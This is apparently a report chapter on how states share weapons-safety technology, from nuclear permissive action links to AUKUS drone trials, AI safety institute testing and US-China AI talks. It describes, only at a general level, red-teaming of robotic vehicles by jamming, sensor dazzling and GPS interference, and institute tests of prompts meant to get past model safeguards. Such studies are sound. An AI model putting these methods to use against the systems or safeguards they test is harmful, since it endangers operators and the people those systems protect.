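Permissive action links (PALs) lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use. According to Bellovin, the United States originally wanted them to keep control of weapons stationed with its allies, although they also protect against terrorists, enemy forces and American troops acting without orders. In late 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry. President Kennedy ordered PALs for the nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962.

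Six months later John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them publicly in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan, partly so that the Soviet government would hear about them. Ding recounts that Americans also passed the idea on through articles and at meetings with Soviet scientists.

A Soviet engineer only needed to know that the Americans thought it worthwhile to put a combination lock in the arming circuit. He could design the lock himself, and nothing in the speech helped him defeat an American one. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, this is about as easy as publication decisions get, because the information was a protective method and the United States wanted the people who could use it to do so.

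The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its own weapons. It is hard to know how much the American publicity contributed, since Soviet leaders had other reasons to control their officers tightly.

### Ding's argument about complex devices

By the 1990s a modern lock was much harder to explain in a speech. Engineers must make it almost impossible to bypass, yet certain to open when the president gives the order. It must also survive years of heat, vibration and handling without affecting the rest of the warhead. Much of the know-how this takes is tacit, meaning that people pass it on by working together and cannot fully write it down, so a set of drawings would not be enough to share it.

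Helping another country with such a device also reveals information about the weapon it is fitted to. An American who explains where the lock goes, and why, reveals something about American warheads, and the other country's engineers have to reveal something about their own warhead if the advice is to fit it. Both governments then worry about spies, and officials who do not understand the physics tend to forbid any exchange to be safe.

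Ding argues that engineers can overcome this only after years of contact. Over that time, they learn which subjects the other side will not discuss and how to phrase a question without revealing a secret, and their security services gradually see that meetings do not lead to leaks. He therefore expects a state to share simple safety ideas even with a bitter enemy, but to share complex devices only when the engineers already trust one another.

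### China and Pakistan

The United States and China began to cooperate on science after their political opening in the early 1970s, and on nuclear science and civil nuclear safety shortly afterwards, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes China as a latecomer that was eager to learn. From 1994 the two countries' weapons laboratories also held exchanges on arms control and on guarding nuclear material.

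When the Chinese asked for help with PALs, the Clinton administration refused. According to Ding, officials feared that explaining a modern lock would reveal too much about American warheads. The laboratory exchanges ended in 1999, after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing warhead designs. The two governments later opened a nuclear security centre together outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official contact on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, but experts from both countries still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

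After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might obtain a Pakistani warhead. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that Washington had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its weapons. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, equipment to detect nuclear material, and training. Officials had also considered sharing PALs but decided against it.

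Pakistan had doubts too, as its officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their arsenal. Reassuring them would have been difficult. Designers build these locks, called permissive action links, to resist anyone who opens and studies them, so a recipient cannot easily check what else is inside, as it could with a fence or a helicopter. Pakistan said it had developed its own codes.

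### Building trust with Russia

The Russian case began in 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The Soviets worried that the American instruments' cables might also pick up electromagnetic signals that revealed secrets about the device. In the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), the Russian weapons scientist Evgeny Avrorin recalls that his colleagues at first struggled to explain this worry without disclosing the secret. The two sides solved the problem by filtering out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the Americans did not need. Avrorin considered the trust built through such episodes the most important result of the tests.

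In December 1992 Rady Ilkaev, from the weapons laboratory at Sarov, asked American scientists about possible talks on difficulties in dismantling Soviet warheads. Washington was slow to respond. In the meantime, Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, used its own money to start a programme of joint seminars. By the end of September 1993 Sandia and its partners had met several hundred Russian specialists and had 40 projects under way with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in total.

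The governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX) agreement in December 1994, and it came into force in June 1995. The first formal workshop on the safety of dismantling warheads took place at Sarov in June 2000, seven and a half years after Ilkaev had raised the subject. Scientists from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explained there that the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide could dissolve explosive stuck to other warhead parts, and the Russians announced that the United States had given them a gift.

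The solvent complicates Ding's distinction a little. It can be named in one sentence, so by his account it is a simple idea that anyone could have published. But the Americans would not have known it was useful unless the Russians had been willing to discuss a problem with their warheads, and that willingness took years to develop. Trust may therefore matter as much for finding out what help a rival needs as for providing it.

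### Working without giving away secrets

**Agreed limits.** According to a 2023 presentation from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the ground rules for the wider laboratory collaboration were that topics had to be unclassified, participants should avoid direct applications to warheads, and exchanges had to benefit both countries. Olga Vorontsova, who worked on the programme at Sarov, says the Russians divided information into what they could never exchange, what only the two countries' specialists could share, and what anyone in the world could have. WSSX mostly dealt with the second category. Ding reports that the safety talks did not cover codes or performance data.

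In negative guidance, the recipient describes what it plans to build, and the adviser says only whether it is on the wrong track. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989 that American scientists had helped the French nuclear programme in this way since the 1970s. The adviser hands over no drawings, but each yes or no can halve the number of possible designs, so ten well-chosen questions could pick out one design from 1,024. The recipient also has to describe its own design first, which an ally like France could accept more easily than a rival could.

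In TOBOS, the most ambitious WSSX project, the recipient built the equipment itself. *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, by Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, describes the Moscow test bed that TOBOS grew out of. Russia's VNIIA institute built the test bed with Sandia's support to improve the monitoring of storage sites, detect intruders and keep a better count of weapons.

Russian institutes and companies then designed AMIS, a system that monitors a warhead's condition while it sits in its container. Sandia had developed a similar system, T-1. The laboratories exchanged systems for testing, and the tests showed that both worked and did much the same job. In TOBOS, the partners took AMIS to Russian Defence Ministry sites in the north of Saint Petersburg and tested versions for storage buildings, road vehicles and trains. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the directorate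 that looks after Russia's warheads took part. The Russian ministry later began to introduce some of the technology at its facilities.

This arrangement reduced the two fears that had blocked a deal with Pakistan. Russians had designed and built the system, so Russian officers did not have to trust an American device next to their warheads. The Americans could test the monitoring method without opening an American warhead to explain it. But the arrangement worked because Russia already had the skill to build such equipment. A country that lacks this skill would have to accept a foreign product or go without.

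Some requests failed even between partners who trusted each other. The Russians expected the United States to supply modern high-speed computers, which can simulate warheads as well as help keep them safe. The State and Commerce Departments refused, and the senior Energy Department official in charge could not persuade them. According to Jerry Freedman, who worked on the programme in Washington, the refusal remained a sore point for years.

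### How WSSX ended

The agreement expired in 2005. Sandia had no new projects under it by 2006 and finished the remaining work by 2009, while Ding treats 2007 as the end of the case. The participants disagree about why the cooperation ended. Several Americans and Russians blame the programme's expansion after 2000 into arms control, counterterrorism and jobs for weapons scientists, which brought in many more laboratories and moved the work closer to secret matters. Rodion Voznyuk, a Russian participant, recalls that politicians told his side in 2003 not to sign new contracts. In 2006 the American side asked for new documents on liability and intellectual property, and negotiating them took years.

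None of them suggests that the engineers had stopped trusting each other. Trust may be necessary for sharing complex technology, but it was not enough to keep the exchange going once officials lost interest or set new conditions. It also fades when people retire. David Nokes and Paul White, two leading American participants, warn in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* that without WSSX a new generation of experts is not forming such relationships.

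### Testing the theory

| Case | What was at issue | Contact between weapons engineers | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Basic locks | Very little | Described the idea openly |
| China, 1990s | Advanced locks | Some, from the 1990s | Refused |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Advanced locks | Little | Refused, but gave other security equipment |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex safety and monitoring technology | Joint tests from 1988, then frequent meetings | Shared |

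All four decisions fit Ding's argument. If each had an even chance of fitting, all four would fit by chance one time in 16. A theory built after the events can easily fit them better than chance, so rival explanations deserve a close look.

Domestic politics mattered. The Cox committee's accusations ended the exchanges with China, whereas Congress had voted money to help secure Soviet weapons. But cooperation with Russia was also hard to defend in Washington. Sandia's director turned down an early invitation to visit because of the political risk, and Nokes remembers a bureaucracy set up to prevent collaboration. Politics also does not explain why the government allowed other laboratory exchanges with China while refusing to discuss locks.

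Law only partly explains which countries the United States helped. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear members to help a non-nuclear state acquire nuclear weapons, and it counts Pakistan as non-nuclear because Pakistan had not tested a weapon before 1967. A cautious lawyer could therefore object to giving Pakistan permissive action links (PALs). The treaty did not prevent the United States from helping China, which counts as a nuclear state because it tested its first bomb in 1964. American secrecy law applied to both China and Russia, so it cannot explain any difference in how the United States treated them, but it helps explain why the work with Russia stayed unclassified.

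Another possibility is that the United States wanted to avoid encouraging more countries to build nuclear weapons. Open help with Pakistan's arsenal might have looked like a reward for building one. This is probably part of why the United States kept its aid secret, though it still spent nearly $100 million on the aid. The concern makes less sense for China, which had already had nuclear weapons for three decades, unless officials expected China to pass the technology on.

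The Soviet collapse is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. It left thousands of warheads in a country short of money and some in newly independent states, and for a while it made Moscow a partner. It also gave Russian institutes a financial reason to cooperate. Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, says that curiosity and money drove his institute at first, and that even small contracts helped a great deal. Voznyuk disagrees that economic need was the main reason. The trust-building of 1988 came before the collapse, and the fear of loose weapons did not lead to a similar exchange with Pakistan. But the collapse changed the danger, the politics and the opportunities for contact all at once, so a single case cannot show which mattered most.

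The cases also don't match well. The United States refused China and Pakistan a lock that sits inside the weapon, while most of what Russia received or developed under WSSX, such as containers, railway cars and monitoring systems, stayed outside it. German Smirnov, who co-chaired the group that handled much of this equipment, says the group dealt with the least sensitive issues. The United States might have refused to explain its latest PALs to Russia as well. This difference fits Ding's point that governments fear exposing the weapon, but it weakens the evidence that trust can overcome that fear.

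The length of contact does not fully explain the different outcomes either. Sandia and VNIIA signed their first eight contracts three years after the American and Russian laboratory directors exchanged visits in 1992. The Chinese exchange lasted about five years without reaching that stage. The Russians may have had an advantage because they could offer something in return. Lev Ryabev, a former deputy minister in Russia's atomic ministry, says that an exchange that benefited only one side would have caused suspicion. Hecker's description suggests that China had less to teach the Americans than it had to learn from them.

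Ding's theory is still the best of these explanations, because it covers the 1960s as well as the 1990s and accounts for the difference between publishing an idea and explaining a device. But much of the evidence for its claims about trust comes from people who enjoyed the work and were recalling it 20 years later.

### An equivalent for autonomous weapons

The precedent has attracted people who worry about military AI. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Its 2021 final report, in the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, recommends research on features that would stop unauthorised people from using an advanced autonomous weapon or reprogramming it by changing key settings. The United States would build these features into its own weapons and "potentially share them with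 Russia and China".

The commission's reasoning resembles the case for PALs in 1962. The commission warns that the United States cannot assume other countries will test their autonomous weapons properly, and that a weapon that acts in unintended ways could start or widen a conflict. A simple version of the idea could be published immediately, such as a drone that needs a code before it arms, or one that stays unarmed until its sensors confirm that it has reached the area its commander chose.

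Making such a lock hard to remove would be much more difficult. A thief who steals a nuclear warhead cannot easily rebuild it without the lock, because the materials are scarce and the design is secret, but somebody who captures a drone may be able to replace its computer with a commercial one and load different software. NSCAI expects makeshift weapons built from commercial parts to be particularly hard to control. A lock that resisted such replacement would have to be built deep into the weapon's hardware and code, and explaining it to a rival would expose both. In another context, the commission concluded that states were unlikely to accept foreign inspection of such code.

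A lock would also not prevent many accidents. The Patriot crews who fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 were authorised to use their weapon, so a PAL would have made no difference. It would not help either when an AI system misidentifies a target for a soldier who is authorised to operate it. Features against unauthorised use therefore have to be combined with the research on testing and robustness discussed in the earlier cases.

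Ding warns that the PAL story doesn't prove governments can easily share safety technology with an enemy. The success of the 1960s involved a simple idea, while many AI safety techniques are more like the complex devices that the United States withheld from China and Pakistan. If so, a government that waits for a crisis before contacting the other side's engineers will probably be too late.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson about early contact. It also warns that technical help could advance China's AI capabilities, and suggests that talks about risk management procedures and incident reports might be safer. Such talks would protect secrets better, but engineers built trust under WSSX by designing containers and testing each other's equipment. It is uncertain whether discussing procedures would prepare American and Chinese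 participants to share anything more sensitive.

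## Joint AI trials and testing among allies

Allies have less to fear than rivals do from sharing safety research, and they have more to gain because their forces may fight side by side. The main example in military AI is AUKUS, a partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Pillar I will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI. The three countries have shared intelligence for decades, but American export law slowed their joint work. They have published very little about how well the AI performed in their joint trials.

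### Retraining drones in flight

In April 2023 more than 70 military staff, civilian officials and contractors took part in the first AUKUS AI trial, at Upavon in southern England, to test whether drones from different countries could find and track military vehicles as a group. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) lists a British drone, the Blue Bear Ghost, and an Australian one, the CT220, but no American drone, although US Air Force and Army laboratories took part. The ground vehicles included a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle, an uncrewed Viking, a hired self-propelled gun and an OT-90, a troop carrier from the former Eastern Bloc. The self-propelled gun and the OT-90 presumably served as targets.

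AUKUS teams developed detection models together and flew them on one another's drones. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) describes this as a surveillance and reconnaissance mission. When the mission changed, the teams retrained a model while the drones were in the air so that it could recognise new targets, then shared it with the other partners.

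The governments did not publish the retraining method. Engineers usually start with a trained detector, show it labelled pictures of the new vehicle, and adjust its parameters until it recognises that vehicle. They can then send the changed parameters to the other aircraft, which takes much less radio capacity than sending the pictures. Sending parameters also lets a country share what its model has learned without handing over its surveillance images, although the AUKUS partners shared some of the underlying data too.

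Retraining in flight makes safety harder to assure. A detector that learns a new vehicle may get worse at recognising old ones, so tests done before take-off no longer fully apply. If somebody labels a friendly vehicle as an enemy, the mistake can quickly reach every partner's drones. The partners could reduce these risks by running each new version on a fixed set of test pictures before sending it out, and by keeping the old version ready to restore. The British ministry mentions "test and evaluation processes", but does not say whether the teams repeated them after each update.

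All three governments issued press releases about the trial, as TWZ's *Drone Swarms Got Targeting System Updates In Flight In Recent AUKUS Demo* noted. The releases described several world firsts but did not give the share of vehicles the drones found, the number of false alarms, or any comparison of the models before and after retraining.

### Attacking robot vehicles in South Australia

The next trial, TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment), tested the resilience of robotic ground vehicles to attack. It ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia, as Savage reported for the defence publication Janes. Britain and the United States supplied the vehicles, and Australia carried out the attacks. The vehicles were unarmed, but they stood in for robotic missile launchers and other uncrewed vehicles on long-range strike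 missions.

The U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) lists three kinds of attack. Electronic warfare can jam the radio links between vehicles and their operators. Electro-optical attacks affect cameras and similar sensors, for example by dazzling them. Attacks on position, navigation and timing interfere with signals such as GPS, so a vehicle loses track of its position or calculates a false one. The scientists checked whether the vehicles could still finish their missions and stay connected to the network, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024).

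The TORVICE attacks cover much more than the altered pictures in most published research on deceiving AI and, like those in DARPA's SABER programme, target whole vehicles. The division of roles was sensible because the Australian attackers had not built the British and American vehicles and had less reason to go easy on them.

The Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI said the partners had carried out "rigorous red teaming" to find and reduce weaknesses. The announcements did not reveal which attacks worked, how many missions failed or what the engineers repaired. Keeping successful attacks secret is easy to defend, since an enemy could copy them. It is harder to justify withholding a rough figure, such as the share of missions the vehicles completed under attack compared with normal conditions, because without one outsiders know only that a test took place.

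In August 2024 Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) reported "significant improvements" in a later trial compared with the Upavon trial, according to Janes. Nobody outside the partnership can judge that claim, because the governments never published the Upavon results.

### How export control slowed the work

An Australian engineer who wants to adapt American military software needs technical data on the US Munitions List. Until September 2024, getting that data usually required a licence or agreement approved by the State Department, and passing it to a British colleague generally required approval too. The AUKUS announcements do not give approval times for the 2023 trials, and governments can use separate exemptions for some of their own transfers. The clearest complaints came from companies, which told the State Department that they needed source code to jointly develop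 systems and make them work together.

In August 2024 the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) created an exemption from 1 September. Partners can now transfer military goods, technical data and services without a licence if they meet these main conditions:

- The transfer is to or within the territory of the three countries.
- Everyone involved is a government department, a registered American exporter, or a British or Australian organisation that both its own government and the United States have vetted as an "Authorized User".
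- The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.
- The transfer stays below the value at which Congress must be notified, and does not involve making certain major weapons abroad.

The department had planned to exclude some source code and the flight-control systems of certain drones, but dropped both exclusions after companies objected. Both changes help work like the Upavon trial. A separate Commerce Department rule had already eased exports of dual-use technology to Australia and Britain in April 2024, according to Sidley's *US State Department Publishes DDTC Rule* (2024). The British defence ministry expected fewer licences, lower costs and faster deliveries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024).

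The remaining exclusions matter more for safety research. They cover some classified jamming and anti-jamming equipment, so the exemption helps least with the kind of problem TORVICE studied. Most items classed as missile technology still need a licence, as do certain anti-tamper parts before installation. A lock for autonomous weapons would need these parts to survive capture. WTTL's *AUKUS Defense Trade Certified* reported that Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the list still excluded too many items critical to AUKUS from the exemption.

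The final rule, the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), reports that more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become Authorized Users by December 2025. Over three months, the department checked licence requests for the two countries against the list and found that about 18% concerned excluded items. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average.

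That sounds like a small remaining burden, but a joint project usually involves many transfers. If each had an independent 18% chance of being on the list, a project with ten transfers would need at least one licence with probability

1 − 0.82^10 ≈ 0.86.

Real transfers within a project are not independent, so some projects will need no licences and others will need many. A wait of 16.6 days hardly matters to a team building a vehicle over several years, but it would rule out retraining a model in flight unless the partners already had a broad approval.

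The exemption also leaves American rules in force over anything a partner makes from technical data received under it. If an Australian team used American technical data to improve a detector, Australia would need American permission to give the result to Japan, even if its own engineers had done most of the work. This is harder to manage with models than with hardware, because nobody can easily separate the American contribution from the others once training has mixed them.

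### AUKUS in 2026

AUKUS ministers announced in December 2023 that the AI technologies would enter national programmes in 2024. In August 2024, Dstl still said this would happen once the technology had been proven. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project* notes that critics have complained about the slow pace of Pillar II.

On 30 May 2026 the AUKUS defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", which will develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles. Deliveries should start in 2027, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). The ministers also promised to widen licence-free trade. They may need to do so for this project, because the Excluded Technology List still covers design and manufacturing know-how for some classified payloads. A company objected that this entry would disrupt AUKUS work,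 but the State Department kept it in the 2025 rule.

In October the partners tested undersea equipment at an exercise in San Diego called Maritime Big Play Pacific. The Australian Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) gives supply caches, sea mines and aerial drones as examples of what the vehicles could carry. Few details of the testing are public. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II Advanced Capabilities webinar transcript* (2026), an official reviewing the past year's work discussed only its unclassified aspects.

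Britain and the United States have also started an AI partnership without Australia. It links the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the Pentagon's CDAO, the office that funds the JATIC test tools, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The governments say the work will focus on trusted systems that can operate together, so shared test methods would be an obvious part of it.

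*Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a policy brief by Bryce Barros for the Australian think tank ASPI, argues that successful experiments alone do not get equipment to soldiers. Barros would judge Pillar II by how well equipment meets agreed requirements and how quickly it reaches military users. The emphasis on performance is useful, but a deadline could make testers reluctant to report a weakness. A trial that shows a vehicle is not ready would make the delivery figures look worse, even though it may be the most valuable trial the partners run.

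### The network of AI institutes

Government AI institutes have a wider and more open arrangement for testing commercial models, which they founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

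The network uses its joint tests mainly to examine testing methods. In the 2024 pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could techniques for making a model run more efficiently. Two institutes could therefore get different results for the same model without either making a mistake.

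In an exercise for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Singapore led tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past safeguards. People and a language model judged the answers. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the automatic judge was more reliable in some languages than in others. A country that relied on English tests, or on a single automatic judge, could miss failures that its citizens would encounter.

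The institutes moved on to testing AI agents in July 2025. Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests of cyberattack skills. The participants focused more on problems with the tests than on ranking the models. They found that they had to read the record of what an agent did, because a score could hide a broken tool or a misunderstood task.

The number of attempts that testers allow shows why common methods matter. If an agent has a chance *p* of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

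1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If an agent has a 10% chance of completing a harmful task on each independent attempt, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A government that allowed one attempt might call the agent harmless, while an ally that allowed ten might call it dangerous. Military partners would face the same confusion if they compared trial results without agreeing on details such as the number of attempts.

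After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and names Britain as coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", which Britain and the United States had already removed from the names of their own institutes. It describes the work fairly well, since the joint exercises had always concentrated on measurement. The members later met in Seoul and published a document on good practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces.

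### Why national security tests usually involve two governments

The network chose open-weight models and tasks that it could largely describe in public. Governments can disclose less about tests for national security risks. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before or around their release, without the rest of the network. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. The institutes published summaries with some scores. For example, o1 solved 45% of 40 public cyber challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. The institutes did not publish their most sensitive questions.

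Such questions are easier to protect in a smaller group. The United States and Britain have exchanged nuclear weapons information under a treaty since 1958, and intelligence for longer. The network has no common security clearance, and some of its members have no comparable agreements with Washington. More members also mean more places where a leak can happen. In a hypothetical case where each government had an independent 2% chance of leaking a question set in a year, the yearly risk of a leak would be about 4% with two governments and 18% with ten.

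Joint testing also depends on companies, which voluntarily give governments early access to models but may not want to give it to ten governments. The European Commission's AI Office, which takes part in the network, also enforces EU law on general-purpose models, so a company could worry that a weakness found in a joint test would later appear in an enforcement case.

The drawback is that the other eight members must largely trust the published summary. The two governments could tell them more without revealing the secret questions, by sharing which kinds of task they tested, how many attempts they allowed and how uncertain the scores were. Those members could then use the network's methods to interpret a test they could not join.

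### NATO and the broader defence arrangements

NATO's Science and Technology Organization runs task groups in which researchers from member states have studied subjects such as the robustness of machine learning and human control of AI. Some of their reports are public, and others go only to NATO governments or selected partners. Under NATO's security rules, anyone who wants to release protected information further generally needs the consent of whoever supplied it. A report that combines results from eight countries may therefore need eight approvals, which gives its authors a reason to leave out the most sensitive findings from the start. The organisation is better suited to sharing test methods than to reporting that a particular ally's system failed.

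The AI Partnership for Defense began in 2020, when the Pentagon invited a dozen friendly countries to discuss military AI. It later added Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore, and it includes countries outside AUKUS and NATO, such as Japan and South Korea. Officials compare how they handle subjects such as testing, data and ethical principles, but the partnership is not a joint testing programme. It has published little beyond short accounts of its meetings.

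More than 50 states, not including China or Russia, have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. These states agree that military AI should have clearly defined uses, undergo rigorous testing throughout its life, and have safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also agree to exchange good practice. The declaration is not legally binding and does not require anyone to share test results. It helps safety research mostly by giving officials in many countries a common list of questions to ask.

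### What excluded countries and outside experts lose

The table compares the arrangements. Several have no published voting rule, so the entries on vetoes describe how control works in practice.

| Arrangement | Members | What they share | Who may publish | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS AI trials | Australia, UK, US | Models, some data, vehicles, attack results | The three governments | Each government over its own information; the US also over exports |
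| Institute network | Nine countries and the EU | Test methods, prompts, results on commercial models | The institutes, usually jointly | Members must agree on joint texts |
| UK–US model tests | Two institutes | Sensitive tests and results | The two institutes | Either government; a developer can refuse access |
| NATO research groups | NATO members, some partners | Studies and test methods | NATO, with contributors' consent | Whoever supplied protected information |
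| AI Partnership for Defense | US and about 15 others | Policy and experience of testing | Participating governments | Each government over its own information |
| Political Declaration | More than 50 states | Principles and good practice | Any state, about its own practice | Nobody, but no state has to disclose results |

The arrangements with the most useful safety findings have the fewest members. Canada, for example, is a close intelligence partner of all three AUKUS countries, but the State Department declined companies' requests to include it in the new exemption because the underlying law covers only Australia and Britain. Canada keeps its own older exemption, which is limited to unclassified items, and gets faster licensing.

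Excluding allies can also harm the partnership's own members. If Canadian or Japanese troops operate near AUKUS drones, they need to know how those drones behave when they lose GPS, and whether the target detector was ever trained or tested on Canadian or Japanese vehicles. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft partly because the identification system between two close allies failed. A country outside the partnership is even less likely to discover such a fault beforehand. AUKUS could test detectors on other allies' vehicles at their request and tell them the results without giving them the model.

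Countries that are not allies lose more, because they may buy similar commercial drones and repeat failures that the AUKUS partners have already found. Some of those failures would endanger civilians anywhere, so a general warning that a type of navigation software fails dangerously when it loses GPS would do a lot of good. The warning would also help an enemy who wanted to attack such vehicles, although GPS jamming is already a well-known tactic.

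AUKUS has some internal checking, because Australian scientists attacked vehicles that other countries supplied. But all three governments want the partnership to succeed, and they alone decide what the public hears. They have announced progress after every trial but published no figures that could show a lack of progress. The institute network's work is much easier to check independently, since outsiders can run many of the same tests on the same open-weight models. The network can be this open because it chose models and questions that are safe to discuss, so its tests cannot show whether a drone will recognise a friendly tank.

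The AUKUS governments could publish how they test, as the network does, while giving up little. A common protocol could specify how many runs a trial needs, what counts as a completed mission and when a retrained model must repeat its safety tests. Parliamentary committees or auditors with security clearances could then check the secret results against the protocol, and allies outside AUKUS could run the same tests on their own vehicles.

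## American and Chinese cooperation on AI safety

The AUKUS countries share drone models because they already trust one another with secrets and do not expect to fight each other. China and the United States have no such trust, and each treats the other as its main rival in AI. Since 2024 their governments have agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, started a dialogue on AI and promised to warn each other of serious incidents. They have not announced any joint research.

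### Official talks

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before the Biden administration left office.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the presidents also agreed to avoid putting AI into nuclear command and control. The wording published by the White House was narrower, and would still allow an AI system to analyse missile warnings and recommend a response, as long as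 a person made the decision. The presidents set up no way to check compliance.

The American and Chinese governments announced no AI talks in 2025. In its AI plan that July, the Trump administration told agencies to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that set AI rules. Days later, China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. According to the Chinese account, Xi named AI as a possible field of cooperation when he met Trump in South Korea in October. In February 2026, neither country endorsed a declaration on responsible military AI that about 35 states supported at a summit in Spain.

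The two governments agreed to new AI safety talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They held the first session in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments formally established the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but the Chinese statement gave few details, as Wu (2026) noted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

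The White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, refers throughout to "AI".

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the two governments had still not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

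Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two descriptions he gave of the agreement. The first was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and the second was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is narrower, because it would let a general approve a campaign and leave every strike in it to software. Even the first would do little unless the people involved had the time and training to disagree with the machine, which the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked.

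The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent described a separate session of the AI dialogue, which the governments had promised for November. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

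### Unofficial talks and the Singapore Consensus

Scientists and former officials can discuss subjects that governments avoid, because nothing they say commits their countries. Since October 2023 Western and Chinese researchers have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines", including one against AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. In Venice that September they called for research on ways to verify that countries and companies respect such limits. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its participants have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms.

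These meetings have produced statements and definitions, but no jointly built tools. Cooperation has gone further in ordinary academic research. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and has remained so, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

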